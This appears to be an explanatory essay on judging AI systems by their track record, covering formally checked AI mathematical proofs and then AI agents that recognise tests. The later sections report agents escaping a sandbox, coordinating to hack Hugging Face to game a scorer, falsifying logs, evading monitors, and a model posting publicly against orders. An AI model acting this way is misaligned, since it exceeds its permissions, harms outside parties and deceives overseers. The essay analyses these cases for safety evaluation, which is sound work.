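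Mistakes of this kind are common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another 7 cases the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, has 3,604 statements and has needed 511 corrections.

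A correct formal statement still doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The bad proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x = 0, although p(0) is 1. They asked for this argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it. Someone who saw only that the theorem had passed would have no idea that the written argument was wrong.

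The researchers found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound a certain function's derivatives up to some order, the paper uses bounds on another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The Lean version needs five because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another problem, because the Lean check doesn't cover that estimate.

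### From checked proofs to unchecked ones

Suppose a mathematician wants to use a result that OpenAI hasn't formalised. She might reason that the model rarely makes mistakes, since a great many of its proofs have passed a Lean check, and that this proof is therefore probably right too.

The formalised results alone can't be used to estimate the model's error rate, because a result is counted as formalised only once Lean has accepted a proof of it. An estimate would also require the number of results OpenAI tried and failed to formalise.

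If 42 of 100 results were formalised, the other 58 could differ widely in how many are correct. In one case, 95 of the 100 are correct and OpenAI ran out of time after formalising 42, so 53 of the remaining 58 are correct, or 91 per cent. In another, only 70 are correct and OpenAI tried to formalise all 100 but managed only 42, so 28 of the remaining 58 are correct, or 48 per cent. Someone who sees only the 42 successful checks can't tell these cases apart. The true share may fall between these figures or outside them, since a correct proof can also be hard to formalise if it uses ideas that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

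The unpublished failures also make it hard to estimate what share of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose the model wrote proofs for 4,000 problems and 300 were correct. If OpenAI's reviewers kept all the correct proofs and let through 2 per cent of the 3,700 wrong ones, 74 of the 374 published proofs would be wrong, or about one in five. If the model had tried only 400 problems and still got 300 right, the same reviewers would have let through only 2 wrong proofs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help. But some of the questions are so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model proposed them itself. If so, even a complete list of failures might be little help in judging how well the model does on problems that people choose.

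The 722 manuscripts are grouped into families, with about two manuscripts per family, so they aren't 722 separate tests. The sign error invalidated three of them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see an error spread this way and suspected there would be more. Even a Lean proof of a dependent result doesn't protect against such an error if the proof assumes the earlier result.

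A random sample would give her much better evidence. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts from different families and found no serious error, the 3/n rule used for driverless cars would put the error rate below about 5 per cent. This would take a lot of expert time. It would take less work to list every result that had no Lean proof on 6 October and record which of them OpenAI later formalises, repairs or withdraws.

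Counting wrong theorems separately from wrong proofs is also useful. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a test of a checking tool called OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but all the main conclusions survived revision. At least one of the eleven seems to predate October, so they may not be among the 722. If the newer manuscripts are similar, a mathematician has good reason to take an unchecked theorem seriously and much less reason to copy a step from its proof. She could also state her own result as conditional on the theorem, as set theorists do with large cardinals, so that readers know what it depends on.

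### A test with a proven error rate

Mathematicians already rely on some results that they haven't proved, and the best example is testing whether a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test, from the 1970s, works as follows for an odd number n:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a number a at random between 2 and n − 2.
3. Raise a to the power d and find the remainder on dividing by n. Square it and take the remainder again, up to s − 1 times.
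4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is certainly not prime.

For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 = 2 × 45, so there is only one remainder to find. Dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so the test shows, without finding any factors, that 91 isn't prime. But 10⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 90, so 91 would have passed if the tester had happened to pick 10.

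Every prime passes for every choice of a. Michael Rabin proved that an odd number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. The chance that such a number passes k rounds with independent choices is therefore at most 1 in 4ᵏ, which is about 1 in a trillion for 20 rounds.

The chance that a passing number is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested. About one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime, so if someone picks such numbers at random and tests each for 20 rounds, at most about 1 in 3 billion of those that pass will be composite.

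Rabin's theorem limits the chance that an odd composite number will pass his primality test, even if an enemy chose the number. A pass doesn't prove that the number is prime, but the tester doesn't have to assume that it resembles earlier ones. Nobody has a similar theorem about OpenAI's model, and its error rate may differ greatly between algebra and geometry.

Repeating the prime test also helps more than asking a similar model for another opinion. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. Three independent reviews would have been fairly reassuring, but these reviewers may all have had the same weakness.

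### Whether probable is good enough

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that if the goal is to find the truth, mathematicians have no good reason to reject this kind of probabilistic evidence. They accept long proofs that could easily contain a mistake, even though a few dozen rounds of a primality test may be less likely to mislead them.

Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that a published proof should convince an expert who reads it without requiring trust in its author. A reader of a probabilistic argument has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. Someone who wanted 91 to look prime could report that it passed the test with 9 and 10 and omit that it failed with 2. This is a good objection to relying on a published list of passes, but a reader can avoid the problem by rerunning the test with her own random numbers. She can't check OpenAI's unformalised proofs this way.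 Fallis's argument works well when the chance of error is known, but the chance of error in those proofs is unknown.

Others think that the kind of support matters as well as the amount. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask when a computer's output can give someone *a priori* knowledge, which comes from reasoning rather than observation. They start with the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that required checking 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month. Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who believes the theorem on this basis is relying on the observation that carefully written programs usually give true results.

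Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may remember proving a lemma that morning. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, unless she has cause to doubt her memory. She doesn't first test her memory and then treat the lemma as an experimental finding. Appel and Haken could likewise rely on their program because they knew what it was doing at each point and would have done the same themselves.

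By contrast, nobody can say what reasoning a trained model is carrying out. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. A long run of correct answers would give people inductive grounds to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey deny that the resulting belief would be mathematical knowledge. They say the same of a neural network that has never misjudged whether a map needs more than four colours.

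Their solution is to attach a transparent proof checker. If the model writes a formal proof and the checker accepts it, people can know the theorem a priori even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, because they understand what the checker does. Tymoczko could object that people are still relying on a machine. But a second, separately written checker would make an undetected fault much less likely, whether or not the resulting knowledge counts as a priori. The harder problem, which Bastounis and his colleagues raise, is that someone still has to make sure the formal theorem is the intended one.

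If a company keeps a proof secret, outsiders are in the same position as with Burge's genius. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until the committee releases the proof, everyone else can rely only on the model's earlier results and the committee's word. OpenAI announced at the same time that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some computations must be. It published that argument and a Lean version immediately, according to Inc. Russia, and three specialists agreed to examine it, including two who had originally proposed the hypothesis.

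### Correct proofs that few people can follow

Some mathematicians would be unhappy with the release even if every proof in it were correct. The Association for Human Mathematics, an American group whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, wants a science that "centres human understanding", according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point in 1994 about the computer proof of the four colour theorem. He thought the controversy reflected a wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

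The manuscripts vary a good deal in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about the ones he had looked at and thought they cited other people's work better than before.

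A mathematician who understands a proof can often see which assumptions it needs and whether the idea would work on another problem. She is also more likely to notice when a step looks wrong. A Lean check provides none of these benefits, but it does mean she won't waste effort trying to understand a proof of a false theorem. Some people have begun trying to understand the proofs. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and constructions that others could reuse, and left the validity of the proofs for later.

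## AI agents that can tell when they are being tested

An AI *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Its test results could then be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, engineers keep a new AI system in a closed environment and will let it out only if it behaves well. A capable system with aims they would dislike also has a reason to behave well, because that is how it gets out. Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the point at which such a system stops cooperating.

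He imagined a long record of real improvement leading up to it. Early driverless cars crash and early military drones make mistakes, but smarter versions do better. After some decades people conclude, with plenty of evidence, that smarter systems are safer. The pattern then fails with the first system smart enough to gain by waiting.

### What 1,000 clean tests could show

Roxanne's fuel gauge was certain to pass her check whether it worked or not. The same is true of a bad system that always recognises tests, but not of one that sometimes misses them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone gives a 10 per cent probability to a system's being of a kind that misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test. Otherwise it always behaves well. If a bad system recognises a share r of tests, and each test is independent, it passes n of them with probability rⁿ. After n passes, the probability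 that the system is bad is

0.1rⁿ / (0.1rⁿ + 0.9).

For 1,000 passes this gives:

| Share of tests a bad system recognises | Probability that the system is bad |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 3.9% |
| 99% | about 1 in 200,000 |

If an agent recognises 99.99 per cent of tests, it would take about 24,000 clean tests to bring the probability down to 1 per cent, whereas a few hundred would be enough if it recognises 99 per cent.

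The last row is too reassuring because it assumes that the tests are independent, and real tests rarely are. If all 1,000 are set in the same invented company, a system that recognises one may recognise them all. In the extreme case, they count as a single test, and the probability falls only from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

A bad system also doesn't need to be very good at telling tests from real work. It could behave well whenever it had the slightest suspicion of being tested, and misbehave only in situations that nobody could plausibly have staged. It would mistake a lot of real work for tests and miss most of its chances to do harm, but it would pass almost every test.

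### Evidence that models recognise tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against deception before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

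The trained model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, so the researchers checked whether this affected its behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it didn't. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On the scale used for the sepsis alarm, where guessing scores 0.5, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The model's score is far below 99.99 per cent, but newer models are more capable, and recognising a test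 when asked isn't the same as noticing one unprompted.

Developers now report on this in *system cards*, documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

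The problem had grown by 2026. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want) without much more work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to recognise that it might be in a test, usually without saying so. Anthropic's researchers inferred this from the model's internal activity, which is harder to interpret than its words. If they are right, counting explicit remarks will miss most of these cases.

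A model that recognises tests and answers more carefully in them may not be hiding bad aims. Models are trained on text that includes plenty of writing about AI tests, and many tests look artificial, so a model could learn to recognise them as it learns to recognise other kinds of text. Training may also have rewarded more careful answers in situations that look like tests.

If a model behaves better in tests it recognises, for whatever reason, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

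### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI recognised that they were in a test and broke out of it in order to pass, which was almost the opposite of what Bostrom had described.

OpenAI's earlier experience had been fairly reassuring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that previous models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed computing environment they work in. A newer model, built to work alone for long periods, often kept trying. OpenAI paused access to it, turned its failures into new tests and added a monitor that could interrupt it. After restoring limited access, the company went several weeks without seeing a serious attempt to get round the safeguards. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it identified a connection between its own agents and an attack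 on another company.

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but some found ways to leave each other messages and get online.

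Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

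There had been signs of trouble for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and staff noticed agents exchanging messages later that month. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

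### What the agents seemed to be after

Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up their message board. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. ("Concluded" here means that they wrote this in their reasoning and then acted on it.) They were wrong. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the attack did not improve their results.

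OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but both reports describe agents trying to get a passing score by forbidden means. Neither found that the agents had been pretending to be harmless while waiting for a chance to escape.

This evidence comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced them. The logs of their actions were not wholly reliable either. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with these logs, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people, but a person reviewing an agent's work would read the same log. An investigator who relies on that log alone is partly in Roxanne's position, because the agent helped to write it.

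The misbehaviour was also concentrated in one part of the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, some of which may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone testing the same model only on solvable tasks might have seen very little wrong with it.

Testing agents one at a time would also have revealed little about the attack. At its height, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then using the message board joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the hacking was clearly unethical. Another hesitated because nobody had authorised the attack, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If each agent had been an independent trial, as the 3/n rule assumes, a few bad decisions would have mattered much less.

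Bostrom had also considered a treacherous turn that involves no pretence. He imagined an AI system whose aim is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better, so its behaviour changes even though its aim doesn't. The July incident looks more like this than like a long deception. Earlier models gave up when they couldn't solve a task, while these could break into other people's computers.

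### A release that OpenAI called off

In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

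So tests can still find problems in a model that recognises some of the tests. In the illustration above, a single failure would have shown that the system was bad, even though 1,000 passes might show almost nothing. Comparing two models is harder. If GPT-6.1 Astra recognised fewer tests than its predecessor, it could look worse without behaving any worse in ordinary use. That would still be a poor reason to release it, since it would mean that the predecessor's results had made that model look better than it was.

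### How developers count past use

Developers increasingly present their evidence in a safety case, as Waymo does for its cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about using them for the most advanced AI is only beginning. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe in the real world was unlikely. It hoped instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

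In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage to be very low but not negligible. It based this on tests, on past use of the model and its predecessors, and on the argument that existing safeguards would make sustained sabotage difficult. The judgement doesn't depend on any one of these being perfect, which is sensible when a model may recognise the tests.

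A better record doesn't always mean lower risk, though. In April Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire her for harder climbs.

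Companies also have to be clear about which system the record covers. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Millions of trouble-free ChatGPT conversations are therefore good evidence about the model with those protections, but much weaker evidence about the model alone.

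OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said it was working towards safety cases, and admitted that it was hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity. It advised developers to keep logs that agents can't alter, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for test recognition that would block further progress.

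A threshold like that is useful only if the measurement behind it is accurate. A developer could get under it by training a model to stop mentioning tests, even if the model still recognised them. OpenAI's guidelines address a similar problem by keeping a model's reasoning hidden from automatic graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, training would encourage it whether or not the model's behaviour improved.

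By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at first, because it is less sure how a new model will behave. As the model gets more access, safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour. Reviewers judge whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access at that stage, so a good record at one stage doesn't automatically qualify a model for the next.

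### Learning from experience

OpenAI's July post also makes a good general case for learning from use. No fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so a company should start with a few users, watch closely and be ready to stop. People who use an agent for many kinds of work will put it in situations no tester would have thought of. And since their work is real, a system that behaves well only in tests will eventually misbehave while doing it.

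This works best if people can see the failures. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one real task in 10,000, or about 100 times in a million tasks. If users notice half of these failures, the company will get around 50 complaints. If they notice only one in 100, it should expect one complaint, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it will get none.

It also helps if models improve gradually, because the first ones to try something dangerous will probably do it badly. The July agents were conspicuous. They had overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services a few days before the attack, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which were very dangerous until decades of regulation and engineering made flying safe.

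Unauthorised activity by AI agents is easier to miss than an aircraft crash. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The need for a review suggests that OpenAI did not notice everything at the time. METR and Redwood also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

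As with Waymo's software releases, people are often about to use a different version of the agent from the one with the good record, and a modest gain in ability can change behaviour a great deal, as when a model stops giving up. Even if the model stays the same, its job may change. Suppose an agent has prepared 10,000 payments for a clerk to approve, and every one was correct. That is good evidence that it can prepare payments, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could send the money itself, since until now someone has looked at every payment before it went out.

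Learning from mistakes also requires being able to recover from them. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model was told to post its results only on the company's private chat system, but the test's own instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly. OpenAI soon took the post down, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public contest built on its idea, a faster way to train a small model. This harmed nobody, but if an agent published a dangerous recipe or someone's medical records, taking them down an hour later might not help.

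People who fear that AI could escape human control altogether think it may be the first technology for which learning from mistakes in this way is too dangerous. A clean record does little to answer their concern. By the 3/n rule, three million tasks without a disaster are still compatible with one disaster in every million tasks, and a popular agent could do a million tasks in a day.
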